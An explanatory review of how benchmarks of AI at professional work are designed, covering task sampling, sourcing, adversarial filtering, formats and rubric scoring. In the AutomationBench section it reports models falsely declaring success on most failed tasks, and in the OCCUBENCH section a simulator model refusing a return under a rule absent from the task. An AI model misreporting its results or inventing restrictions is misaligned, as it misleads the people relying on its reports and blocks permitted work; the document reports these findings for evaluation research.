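For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers about O\*NET tasks in their occupations that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly. Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they worried about their job. The data cover 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, and the most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

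For JobBench, Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average above 3, ranked them by total wages and ended up with 35. Within these, they kept duties that also scored above 3 and that they could turn into gradable digital tasks with suitable materials. JobBench therefore uses wages, as GDPval does, and differs from it largely in the duties it tests.

Reporters appear in both GDPval and JobBench, and the duty they most want to delegate is checking facts against reference materials. In one GDPval task, the model receives a packet of sources and must produce an edited article. In one JobBench task, the model must compare water-quality data across several years, find where pollution exceeded the limits, and prepare material for a story. The JobBench task therefore tests preparatory work that the GDPval task leaves out.

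The argument for sampling tasks that workers want automated is that people are more likely to adopt tools that relieve them of work they dislike, and wages and GDP cannot identify that work. But other people also have a stake in the choice. For example, reporters may be happy to hand over fact-checking that their readers would rather they did themselves. Asking workers what to automate also does not guarantee that AI will only help them, since a system that checks facts reliably could put a newsroom researcher out of work.

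The survey also has few ratings per task. Shao and colleagues collected 7,016 before filtering, which is at most about eight per task in the final data. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average of eight has a standard error of about 0.4, so the survey can barely distinguish a task rated 2.8 from one rated 3.2, and JobBench's cutoff falls between the two. Recruiting through LinkedIn and the online work platforms Prolific and Upwork may also have favoured people who are comfortable with technology.

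### Sampling from records of AI use

A designer can also start from what people already ask AI to do, and draw tasks in proportion to how often each kind appears in a company's logs. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes how Anthropic matches anonymised conversations with its model Claude, and requests that other software sends to it, to O\*NET tasks. Anthropic then calculates a figure for each occupation $k$:

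$$R_k=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $r_i$ measures how far AI use has reached task $i$, and $w_i$ is the estimated share of working time spent on it. Since the tasks come from O\*NET, a designer can compare usage with wages or workers' preferences task by task.

Logs show what people do rather than what they say they would like. They contain requests as users write them, including vague and badly worded ones, and can reveal new uses within weeks. O\*NET takes longer to add new kinds of work, and its current release lists 338 new or revised task statements that still await data collection.

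Usage logs only include people who use the product, and those people tend to bring it work that it does well. Someone who got a poor answer to a tax question may not ask another. A suite sampled from logs could therefore make a model look better than it would on the full range of work. Privacy is another obstacle, because a useful task often needs the files that came with a request, and those may be confidential.

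Shao and colleagues offer some evidence that usage logs underrepresent demand for automation. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of usage on Claude.ai in December 2024 and January 2025. This is suggestive, but interpreting it requires knowing what share of the workforce those occupations employ. If the share is about 1%, they are not underrepresented. The figure also describes one chatbot at a time when far fewer people used AI.

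Logs are a good basis for measuring how well a system serves its current users. Data on wages or employment are more suitable for claims about the economy, and surveys of workers can help a company decide what to build next. Most suites report results by occupation or field, so readers can reweight the scores for a different purpose if the suite has enough tasks in each group.

### Work that these rules leave out

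Physical work is the most obvious gap. GDPval excludes it by design, and the survey behind JobBench covered only tasks that people can do on a computer. Wang and colleagues included two benchmarks of physical tasks, but found that instructions in this area are often as simple as "pick up trash", and few jobs consist of such isolated actions. Chatbot logs cannot fill the gap either, because they may include a plumber's question about a leaking valve but not the repair itself.

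Gaps in the coverage of interpersonal work are harder to notice. Wang and colleagues had a language model label every O\*NET task as either digital or physical. A manager's conversation with an unhappy employee must be given one of these labels, so the estimate that management is 88% digital may count a lot of conversation as digital work. The benchmarks barely cover the activities that O\*NET groups under interacting with others, and GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between individuals. A suite can therefore include management occupations but mostly test work on spreadsheets and reports.

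GDPval also excludes tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but have never written down. An accountant may know, for example, which client always sends the wrong version of a file. A designer can use wages, surveys or logs to select that accountant's job, but will miss this kind of knowledge by working only from O\*NET's task statements, which do not contain it.

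Finally, O\*NET describes paid work in the United States. Farming falls below GDPval's 5% threshold there but would pass it in many poorer countries, where much of the work is also informal and missing from official wage figures. The same job title may also involve different work in different countries. An accountant in Lagos deals with different tax law, software and clients than one in Chicago, so a translated American task would not represent Nigerian accounting.

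## Getting realistic tasks from working professionals

To turn O\*NET's statement that credit analysts study financial statements into a task, a designer needs a request, the financial statements and a finished analysis, or at least a list of what a good one would contain. Designers can buy this material from people who have already done the work, pay professionals to write it, set up a simulated workplace that produces it, or have an AI model generate it.

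### Buying finished projects

Most of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects are jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a platform where clients hire freelancers. They ruled out categories that usually involve physical work, a team, contact with the client, or a long wait before anyone can judge the result (as with improving a website's search ranking). They advertised in the remaining 43 and recruited 358 freelancers, who sold them 550 samples of past work for $15 to $200 each, with an average of $41.

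Each freelancer supplied the brief, the input files and the finished work. Reviewers discarded unsuitable projects and asked for missing or sharper files. They blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. They also rearranged every brief under three headings, keeping the client's wording where they could. Around 40 projects came from other sources, mostly digital work that the researchers found online and used with the creators' permission.

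Graders examine the results in a web-based viewer that shows images, video, 3D models and documents and plays sound. The suite excludes desktop software because the viewer cannot run it. Brand and Burnham think this requirement is why the suite leans towards multimedia work.

The projects took freelancers 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average, but a few very large ones raise these averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200. Freelancers reported the figures themselves, and some estimated a fair price rather than giving the amount a client had paid.

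The main advantage of buying projects is that somebody wanted the work done, so the briefs contain details that are hard to invent. In one brief, the client requested three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for an apartment, explained how the floor plan labels the rooms, and pointed out a door that appears in a separate image.

The tasks leave out the conversation between client and freelancer. The freelancer supplies the brief after finishing the job, when any misunderstandings have been cleared up. Mazeika and colleagues count this as a strength because it ensures that the brief contains enough information, but it also means that the tasks don't test the ability to find out what a client wants. The average payment of $41 buys a copy of the files but not much time to reconstruct how the job went. Brand and Burnham say they cannot tell what nuance is missing because authors had too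 little incentive to make tasks realistic, and that removing private details may simplify the data. They also think a tidy package of files is more realistic for freelance work than for an office job, since freelancers usually start with little background.

The suite's projects resemble the freelance market more closely in length than in content. Mazeika and colleagues compared the projects' completion times with those of 275 actual Upwork jobs. To compare the mix of work, they classified the names of Upwork's categories rather than individual jobs, and they note that the jobs themselves lean more towards software.

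*DeliverBench* (2026) tries to restore the missing exchanges. Lawyers, bankers and other experts supply projects that lasted weeks or months, including intermediate versions and the feedback on them. They also help divide each project into stages and specify what each person involved knows. The model then receives information and comments that depend on what it asks for and submits. This method requires much fuller records than a brief and a finished product, and experts must repair or drop tasks when the records have gaps.

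### Paying experts to write tasks

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues hired professionals to write tasks based on their own jobs. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview and a background check, complete training and pass a quiz. The researchers selected fewer than one in ten applicants, and those selected had 14 years of experience on average.

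An expert wrote a request, attached any reference files and supplied the deliverable. An AI model then flagged possible faults, such as a task that seemed to take only five minutes, but the expert decided what to change. Next, a generalist checked that the task followed the project's rules. A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether the task was typical of their work and whether a colleague could complete it with the context provided. A third reviewer sent the task back for revision until it was good enough. Tasks went through five human reviews on average and never fewer than three.

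Professionals can write tasks modeled on work that nobody could sell. A nurse can't hand over a patient's chart the way a freelancer can sell an old animation, but can write a similar case. Experts rated the full set's tasks 4.43 out of 5 for how well they represented the occupation. This is encouraging, although most reviewers came from the same pool as the task writers and probably shared their idea of a good task.

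The review process also encourages task writers to spell everything out, because a task fails review if another professional could not complete it from the materials. Graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified and only 2–3% overspecified. But Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people at work often have to find out what the task is. To test how much this matters, they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Its score on the original tasks therefore depended partly on the detail in the prompts.

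Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, attributes overspecification to people writing benchmark tasks the way they write prompts, which are meant to help a model succeed rather than test whether it can. Bercovich draws on more than a year of writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal Bench, a suite of command-line work, but the explanation fits office tasks too.

### Staging a workplace

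To produce the input files for APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues staged 33 short projects, with one expert in each playing the customer. In 22 of them, all the organisations were fictional. After each project, experts wrote 8 to 20 tasks that a model could do with the project's files. Other experts, who had not seen the tasks, attempted 96 of them. They took an average of 1.37 hours per task, less than the 1.70 hours the tasks' creators had estimated. The trial revealed minor problems in a tenth of the tasks.

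Staging tasks in an invented firm avoids most confidentiality problems and lets a designer include duplicate files and half-finished work, so the model has to decide which spreadsheet is the right one, as an employee would. But a newly invented firm has no former employees and no ten-year-old policies that everyone ignores. Brand and Burnham say they cannot judge how realistic the constructed mess is.

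The tasks also differ from the work that 227 professionals described in a survey by Vidgen and colleagues. Preparing and giving presentations takes up 15.1% of consultants' core working time and 11.9% of bankers', yet only six of the 480 tasks ask the model to create or edit a presentation. In 422 tasks, the only output is a message. Some of those messages may contain figures that would go on a slide, but the model doesn't have to make the slide.

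*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) combines a large, messy set of files with requests as short as a colleague might send. The data company Surge AI released the suite in autumn 2026, with 50 tasks in healthcare and 80 in finance. The shortest healthcare request is "Please draft a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M." The model has to interpret "M&M" as a morbidity and mortality conference, where clinicians review cases that went badly, and choose appropriate content for the document.

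| | GDPval (220 public tasks) | DAYJOB healthcare (50 tasks) | DAYJOB finance (50 public tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length of request | 337 words | 49 words | 81 words |
| Average number of input files | 1.2 | 19.8 | 25.7 |

Some of the files are irrelevant, out of date or contradictory. In one finance task, a bank's memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but a later chat message from the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25%. The model receives that message only as a screenshot.

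Some requests are based on a mistake. In one, an urgent-care clinician wants a quick opinion on lab results before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a form of facial paralysis. The chart also records slurred speech and neck pain after moving furniture, which could mean a torn artery and a risk of stroke. To pass, the model must question the diagnosis and recommend an urgent transfer. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that the neck pain could have a vascular cause but accepted the diagnosis. A request that listed the symptoms and asked for a diagnosis would not have exposed this failure.

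DAYJOB doesn't let the model ask for clarification, which is an ordinary part of work. Its instructions tell the model to infer its role from the files and finish the task alone, whereas a careful professional might phone the clinician. How often a request contains a hidden error is also a design choice. If these errors are more common in the suite than at work, a model's failure rate on DAYJOB will overstate how often it would fail in an average week.

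The long completion times, which average 13.6 hours in healthcare, are the authors' own estimates. The creators of the APEX-Agents tasks overestimated completion times by about a quarter. Surge AI has since extended the suite to tax and law, and in December to accounting with *DAYJOB* (2026).

### Generating tasks with a model

Professionals' time is expensive, and some workplaces are closed to outsiders. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to simulate the software of workplaces such as emergency departments, customs offices and fish farms. The simulating model, Gemini 3 Flash, receives a list of functions, a starting state and rules. Whenever the tested model calls a function, the simulator makes up the response. In one task, the tested model controls a delivery vehicle whose battery must stay above 15%. DeepSeek V3.2 failed because it set off with 28% and arrived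 with 12.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 recharged first and passed.

Models also generate the tasks. For each of 100 scenarios, the system produces reference documents on 16 subtopics, then writes the environment, instructions, solution plan and rubric. It attempts each task several times, with and without the plan, to check that the task can be solved. The final suite has 382 tasks in 65 specialised fields, far more fields than a team could cover by building working software for each.

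The drawback is that nothing ties the simulation to a real workplace. Hu and colleagues say the simulation can test whether a model checks the right things in the right order, but not how the model handles exact real-world data. A simulator can also break its own rules. When GPT-5.2 replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, the average score of eight tested models fell from 67.9% to 29.3%. GPT-5.2 had invented empty hospital rooms, left a specialist off a staff list and refused a product return under a rule that was not in the task. With a third simulator, Qwen 3.5 Plus, 24 of 28 pairs of models ranked in the same order as with Gemini 3 Flash. This agreement makes the rankings more credible, but it doesn't show that either simulator resembles a real emergency department.

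del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-Building Benchmarks*, generate exams directly from O\*NET. They took 2,058 core tasks from occupations in business and finance, computing, and management, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet what materials and tools a practical exam for each would need. Only 149 tasks, or 7%, were suitable for a remote exam using text and data alone, with no tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. This figure describes the reach of text-only exams and says nothing about how much of the work AI can do. It also depends on Claude's judgement of what each task requires.

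For each of the 149 tasks, a model writes an exam consisting of an overview, instructions, invented materials, submission rules, an answer key and a program that marks the answers. It then checks that the exam makes sense and that the answer key earns full marks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced valid exams for 83% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and OpenAI's o3 for 16%. One rejected exam relied on programmers' own reports of whether their corrections had worked, instead of testing the corrections.

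These checks can show that an exam is consistent, but not that it resembles the job. One of the 149 tasks is to monitor the performance of accounting staff and decide on promotions and dismissals. Models averaged 79.9% on its exam, but a text exam can only provide written facts about imaginary employees, so it doesn't test the monitoring. The prompts also ask for materials with "predictable outcomes", which makes the exam easier to mark but the materials less like real accounts.

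A model might also do better on exams it wrote itself. On the 13 tasks for which all three models wrote valid exams, o3 averaged 43 points on its own exams, against 26 for Claude and 21 for Gemini. But Gemini scored lowest of the three on its own exams, so any advantage is inconsistent, and 13 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

Generated exams are useful mainly because they are easy to replace and start from a systematic list of work. They seem better suited to tracking progress on narrow duties than to measuring whether a model can do a job.

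### Keeping only the tasks that models fail

Designers may select or rewrite tasks to make them harder, whatever the tasks' source. People writing tasks for APEX-Agents could see how GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro responded and revise the tasks accordingly. Hu and colleagues dropped tasks that a model always or never solved, and kept the hardest version of each remaining task. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because AI could already do many such projects, but they did not remove individual projects from other categories for this reason.

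A hypothetical example shows how such selection can affect scores. Suppose a law firm has 1,000 contract reviews, of which 700 are routine and 300 are difficult. Model A passes 90% of the routine reviews and 30% of the difficult ones, or 720 reviews (72%) overall. A designer then builds a suite from the 280 reviews that A failed. Of these, 70 are routine and 210 are difficult, so difficult reviews make up 75% of the suite but 30% of the firm's work.

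Model B has the same pass rates as A on both kinds of review, but its failures are unrelated to A's. Model C is better and passes 95% of the routine reviews and 65% of the difficult ones. Their expected scores are:

| Model | All 1,000 reviews | The 280 reviews that A failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 72% | 0% |
| B | 72% | 45% |
| C | 86% | 72.5% |

A and B are equally good at the firm's work, yet their scores on the suite differ by 45 points. The suite also exaggerates progress, since C is 14 points better than B at the firm's work but scores 27.5 points higher on the suite. In practice the gap between A and B would usually be smaller, because models tend to fail on some of the same tasks and A might pass a few of these reviews on a second attempt.

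Researchers studied this problem in language tests well before the workplace suites appeared. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering questions with a stronger model lowered the scores of every model tested. It also warned that the resulting set can be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filtering model. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that filtering can remove whole skills the work requires from the test, because the filtering model already has them.

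The launch results of APEX-Agents fit this pattern. The three models available to task authors scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, while two models outside that group, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, scored 24.0% and 23.0%. Gemini 3 Flash even beat Gemini 3 Pro, which belongs to Google's larger and usually stronger line. But other differences could explain the higher scores. Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5. Grok 4 was not available to task authors either, yet it scored only 15.2%.

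By June 2026 the top score had reached 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Better models surely account for much of that rise, but some may have come from tasks that were hard mainly for late-2025 models. Brand and Burnham consider it unclear how far the revisions made the tasks unrepresentative of actual work.

The argument for selecting difficult tasks is that a task every model passes adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot show which model is better. Grading such a task can also take a lot of expert time, over nine hours per model in GDPval. Bercovich likewise argues that good tasks should be difficult, although that does not justify what Bercovich calls "clerical difficulty", which makes a task laborious without making the underlying problem harder.

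This defence works for ranking models, but not for estimating how much of a job a model can do, because the easy tasks are part of the job. A law firm that wants to know how many contract reviews it could delegate needs to count the routine ones.

A designer can serve both purposes by recording how many tasks the filter removed and testing a random sample of them. In the example, the filter removed 72% of the reviews and kept 28%, so the score for the whole job is

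$$S = 0.72\,e + 0.28\,h$$

where $e$ is the model's pass rate on the removed reviews and $h$ its pass rate on those kept. Model B passes 82.5% of the removed reviews and 45% of the others, which gives 72%, its true rate. The designer could estimate $e$ from perhaps 50 of the 720 removed reviews and spend most of the grading budget on the hard ones. Anyone reusing a published suite can make this correction only if its designers say how many tasks they discarded and keep some of them.

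## Task formats, from exam questions to long projects

After choosing what work to test, designers decide what the model receives and what it must produce. Most work fits several formats, and a model can do well in one and badly in another.

### One insurance claim in three formats

In an invented dispute, a pipe bursts on 14 March and floods a kitchen. The insurer rejects the claim because the policy excludes homes left unoccupied for more than 30 days, and the owner has been abroad since 10 February. But the policy defines "unoccupied" as nobody sleeping there with the owner's permission. The owner's son spent the night of 1 March in the house, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

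A multiple-choice version states these facts, quotes the definition and offers four decisions. It tests whether the model can apply a rule to facts that someone else has picked out. A model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time on average, and mentioning the son hints that the visit matters.

In a file-deliverable task, the model gets a folder containing the current policy, an outdated one, the rejection letter, the electricity readings and forty emails. It must write a decision memo and a letter to the owner. To get this right, it has to find the definition, notice a passing remark about the son and check it against the electricity used that night. The grader also has to assess the writing.

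In a simulated claims office, the owner is on the phone and mentions the son only if asked whether anyone else used the house. The model can reopen claims but can approve payments only up to £5,000, and the repairs cost £8,200. A program checks that the claim is open again, that a senior colleague has the payment request and that no money has gone out. This version tests whether the model asks the right question and stays within its limits. A rude or confusing explanation to the owner would not lower the model's score unless the designer adds a check for it.

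Testing a model on the same case in several formats can help locate a weakness. If the model passes the multiple-choice version but fails the office version, the failure probably comes from some part of the task other than understanding the rule.

### Questions and written replies

| Format | What the model receives | What it must produce | Abilities that become visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
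| Multiple choice | A question and possible answers | One choice | Knowledge, applying rules to given facts |
| Short answer | A question, sometimes with files or web access | A number, name or phrase | Recall, calculation, finding facts |
| Open-ended reply | A request | Free text | Explanation, judgement, tone |
| Multi-turn conversation | Messages that arrive one at a time | A series of replies | Asking questions, keeping track of details |
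| File deliverable | A brief and input files | A document, spreadsheet, drawing or video | Combining sources into finished work |
| Simulated workplace | A request, tools and records | The right changes to the records | Following policy, avoiding side effects |
| Graphical computer use | Screenshots of software | Mouse and keyboard actions | Reading screens, operating programs |
| Long project | A large brief, many files and several programs | A finished product | Planning, recovering from mistakes |

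Guessing inflates multiple-choice scores. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among $n$ options, its expected score is

$$S = k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest would score 70% on average with four options and 64% with ten. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, uses ten. Extra options reduce the effect of luck, but the model can still recognise the correct answer among the options.

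Short answers remove that help and are still easy to mark, as long as the grader accepts different ways of writing the same answer. But they can leave out much of how the answer was reached. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 everyday tasks based on patterns in requests to personal assistants. One task is to find a restaurant that suits a group's budget, diets and travel times, and to write a note naming the files behind the choice. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but according to an email it is booked for a private event that evening.

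Models chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%). Only 220 attempts (26%) met all nine criteria, and 518 failed solely because they didn't name the required sources. If the task had asked only for the restaurant's name, it would have looked almost solved. The stricter result matters much more to users who want to check the recommendation before booking than to those who only want a place to eat.

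Open-ended replies let graders assess explanation and tone, but graders can't use an answer key because two good replies may have few words in common.

### Simulated customers and colleagues

A conversation task can give the model a fixed transcript and ask for the next reply, as in HealthBench. This format is easy to repeat, but it can't test whether the model would have asked the right questions earlier in the conversation. In a live conversation, each user message depends on the model's previous reply, so the user's part has to be played, usually by another AI model with instructions about what the user wants and how they behave.

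Koc and colleagues describe τ-bench, which puts the tested model in a customer-service role with a written policy and compares the final database with the correct one. In the telecom tasks of its successor, τ²-bench, the customer must also take some of the steps to fix the problem, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. The model therefore has to give instructions that the customer can follow.

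*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) builds such tasks by setting up the company's records, the customer's goal and behaviour, and policies on what the model may do. Its checks cover the final records, any side effects and the dialogue itself. It discards tasks whose goals are ambiguous or whose conversations repeatedly fail to end. This makes the scores more dependable but removes some of the hardest customers, such as those who don't know what they want or keep returning to the same complaint.

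The simulated customer also affects how hard the test is. The test becomes easier if the customer gives every detail without being asked, and can become impossible if it fails to follow its instructions. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which used DeepSeek V4 Flash both to play the users and to judge the conversations in the VitaBench suite, warns that its scores are not directly comparable with earlier published ones.

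Evaluations test work among colleagues even less. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying et al., 2026) simulates organisations whose members hold meetings, delegate work and review each other's drafts over several months. It turns selected assignments into 406 test tasks, each a self-contained request with the files available at that point in the simulation. The simulated office relationships helped to create the tasks, but the tested model doesn't have to manage any relationships itself.

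Designers favour conversations that end in a refund or a booking for practical reasons. A database can show whether a customer got a refund, but not whether a manager broke bad news well, and the effects of such a conversation may take months to appear. A simulated employee may also be much easier to reassure than a real one. Human participants would be more realistic, but they are expensive and never react exactly the same way twice.

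### File deliverables and the influence of format

Tasks that ask for a file test whether a model can turn source material into something a colleague could use. A broken file fails that test even if its content is correct. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The team eliminated the squares with a more detailed prompt, which instructed the model to convert its files to images and inspect them.

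Results in GDPval vary sharply with the type of file. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives these win rates against professionals:

| Deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude also reached 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. Surprisingly, language models did worst on plain text. The Decoder suggests that neat layout impressed the graders even when the content was no better. That may be so, but Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the plain-text tasks tend to involve different occupations and kinds of work. Wei and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results by file type. To isolate the effect of layout, a designer could have experts grade the same content twice, once as plain text and once as a formatted document.

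GPT-5 did worse on GDPval tasks when the prompts were shortened, which is better evidence that format matters because only the instructions changed. But Patwardhan and colleagues tested only one model, and they used an earlier version of the public tasks, so the win rates can't be compared with their main results.

### AutomationBench: a workplace with changing records

In a simulated workplace, the model's actions change the records, and a mistake can affect people or accounts outside the request. AutomationBench, by Shepard and Salimans, has 600 public tasks, 100 each in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Its leaderboard uses a separate private set. AI models generated the tasks from patterns in Zapier customers' workflows, with a focus on workflows that are difficult to set up.

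The tested model has two tools. One searches the descriptions of about 500 commands across the 47 simulated applications and returns the five best matches, and the other runs a command. The model has up to 50 steps and can't ask questions.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* sets out one sales task. The model must mark the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal" as won and notify the right team. To do so, it has to:

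- choose between deals with Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation
- convert €120,000 into dollars at the newer of two exchange rates, 1.30, to get $156,000
- use the newer of two records of the customer's status, which lists it as "Enterprise" instead of "Mid-Market"
- find the email that says which team handles Enterprise customers
- notice an urgent support case filed under the customer's parent company, which means that a second team needs the message

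The program then makes six checks. Three confirm that the right deal is closed and both teams have the correct details. The other three confirm that no notice went to the wrong teams. A model that did nothing would pass the last three, so partial credit could reward inaction. Zapier's official score avoids this by requiring every check to pass.

To confirm that the tasks were solvable, Shepard and Salimans wrote hints about which commands to use. With the hints, even small models scored around 80–100%. The researchers also tested how much of the difficulty came from finding the right commands by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro only the tools each task needed. Its score rose by about half, from 9.6% to 14.3%, but it still failed about six tasks in seven, so most of the difficulty came from something other than finding the commands.

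Exact checks of the final records cost little to run and are consistent, but they can fail a message that describes a meeting correctly without using its exact title. They also don't cover the model's closing report. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly declared success in 72% of its failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. An employer would much prefer an honest admission of failure to a false claim of success, but both score zero.

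Scores have risen quickly since April 2026, when the best result was 9.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 41.4% for that model, and Zapier's current top scores by area range from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. Zapier has revised the suite since launch, so some of the rise may come from changes to the tasks.

A different scoring rule produces much higher scores. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports the share of objectives a model completes without breaking any business rules. Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6% on this measure in July, while OpenAI lists it at 17.4% on AutomationBench. The top score on *AutomationBench-AA* is now 79.3%, which isn't comparable with Zapier's strict pass rates.

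### Using software by sight

Many older programs have no API, so a model has to work from screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. This tests whether it can read a crowded screen and recover from a wrong click. The grader can also fail, for example if it looks for a button that has moved. *UI-CUBE* (2025) avoids this by checking the application's data instead of its appearance.

Failed attempts also need checking. *LegacyWorld* (2026) points out that a model can fail a task and still leave lasting changes in an old record system, so each of its tasks specifies which changes are allowed and which are forbidden.

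Designers can't assume that a model will use the screen just because a task involves graphical software. In Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues found that graphical programs were the main intended tool in 34% of the public tasks, yet models often wrote scripts instead. A script that produces the right file is a good solution for an employer, but it is no evidence that the model can operate the program.

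### Agents' Last Exam: long professional projects

Long projects combine several of these demands, and an early misunderstanding can ruin hours of later work. In GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks that take a person under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Longer tasks may also differ in other ways, however.

Professionals submitted projects for Agents' Last Exam. Reviewers screened the projects, engineers turned them into working tests and tried them out, and an expert committee checked the result. Some of the 1,490 task instances are variations on the same workflow. One manufacturing workflow has 18 instances with different workpieces.

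Most often, the output must first meet a basic condition. For example, a cutting tool's path must not cause a collision. If the output fails, the whole task scores zero. Otherwise, a program measures quality, such as how closely the finished surface matches the reference. A few visual tasks use an AI judge that answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

A single attempt costs $3–10 on average and can take hours, so Sun and colleagues divided the public tasks into three tiers. Near-Term contains work that leading models can partly do. Full-Spectrum has at least one task from each of the suite's 55 fields. Last-Exam contains the hardest tasks. A few tasks belong to more than one tier. The table compares the best pass rates at launch with the latest ones on Sun and colleagues' leaderboard for the same version:

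| Subset | Tasks | Best at launch | Latest best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 53.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 23.6% | 32.7% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| All distinct tasks | 152 | 24.0% | 38.2% |

At launch, every system scored either 0% or 2.6% on Last-Exam, so none fully passed more than one of the 38 tasks. Strict scoring only partly explains this, because the best average was 12.8% even with partial credit. But Sun and colleagues describe the tier as work on which most models score zero. If they chose tasks partly on that basis, near-zero results were to be expected and are weak evidence about professional work in general. The latest score of 15.8% amounts to six tasks, so passing one more would add 2.6 points.

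Sun and colleagues examined the failures of one system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that lack of specialist knowledge was a bigger obstacle than operating the software.

A newer version has 122 public tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads it with 47.5%. This score isn't comparable with those in the table above because the tasks have changed. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows that Claude Opus 5.5 passes 38.2% of the old set and 43.4% of the new one, while GPT-6 Astra passes 34.2% and 42.6%. The new set has only two legal tasks, too few to draw firm conclusions about legal work.

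Readers also need to check which measure a company reports. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which matches the model's average score with partial credit on the old set. Its pass rate on that set is 34.2%.

### Realism against control

The most realistic setting is usually the hardest to reproduce. Koc and colleagues mention ClawBench, which has 153 tasks on live websites. A shop may change its prices or checkout page between runs, so the second model faces a different test. WebArena avoids this by hosting its own shopping, forum and map sites.

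AutomationBench gives every model the same starting records, and repeated runs usually differ by less than a percentage point. The tradeoff is that its simulated companies are unusually passive, and nobody replies to a misdirected email or changes the request halfway through. Gaia2, which Koc and colleagues also describe, simulates a phone whose contents keep changing while the model works. If the designer scripts those changes in advance, every model can still face the same interruptions.

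LegacyWorld took workflows from real organisations and checked them on live systems, or on test copies where that wasn't feasible. It then ran the models in isolated virtual machines, so the tasks are based on real software but a failed attempt can't damage anyone's records.

Control matters more when comparing models, because an unnoticed change in the test can look like a difference in ability. An insurer deciding whether to let a model handle disputed claims could start with a controlled suite to choose a few candidates, then test them on its own past cases without tidying the files. It would also need a supervised trial with real calls, because past cases would not show how a model deals with an angry customer.

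## Scoring work that has no single right answer

Two claims handlers could write very different but equally good letters to the owner of the flooded kitchen. A grader can mark each letter against a rubric, or compare two letters and choose the better one, instead of using an answer key.

### How rubrics work

Several later rubric suites follow the example of OpenAI's HealthBench, in which models reply to health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed the suite with 262 physicians in 60 countries, who wrote the rubrics. Each criterion describes something a reply should or shouldn't do and has a positive or negative weight.

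Suppose a user's father has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes, and the user asks whether an antacid would help. An invented rubric in this style might be:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Explains what to do until it arrives | +6 | No | No |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting to see if an antacid helps | −10 | No | Yes |

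The score for a reply is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the description fits the reply and 0 if it doesn't. Reply A scores 14/20, or 70%, and Reply B scores −6/20, or −30%. The overall score is the average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

An average score can hide rare but dangerous replies. The survey reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower and they still handled emergencies unreliably.

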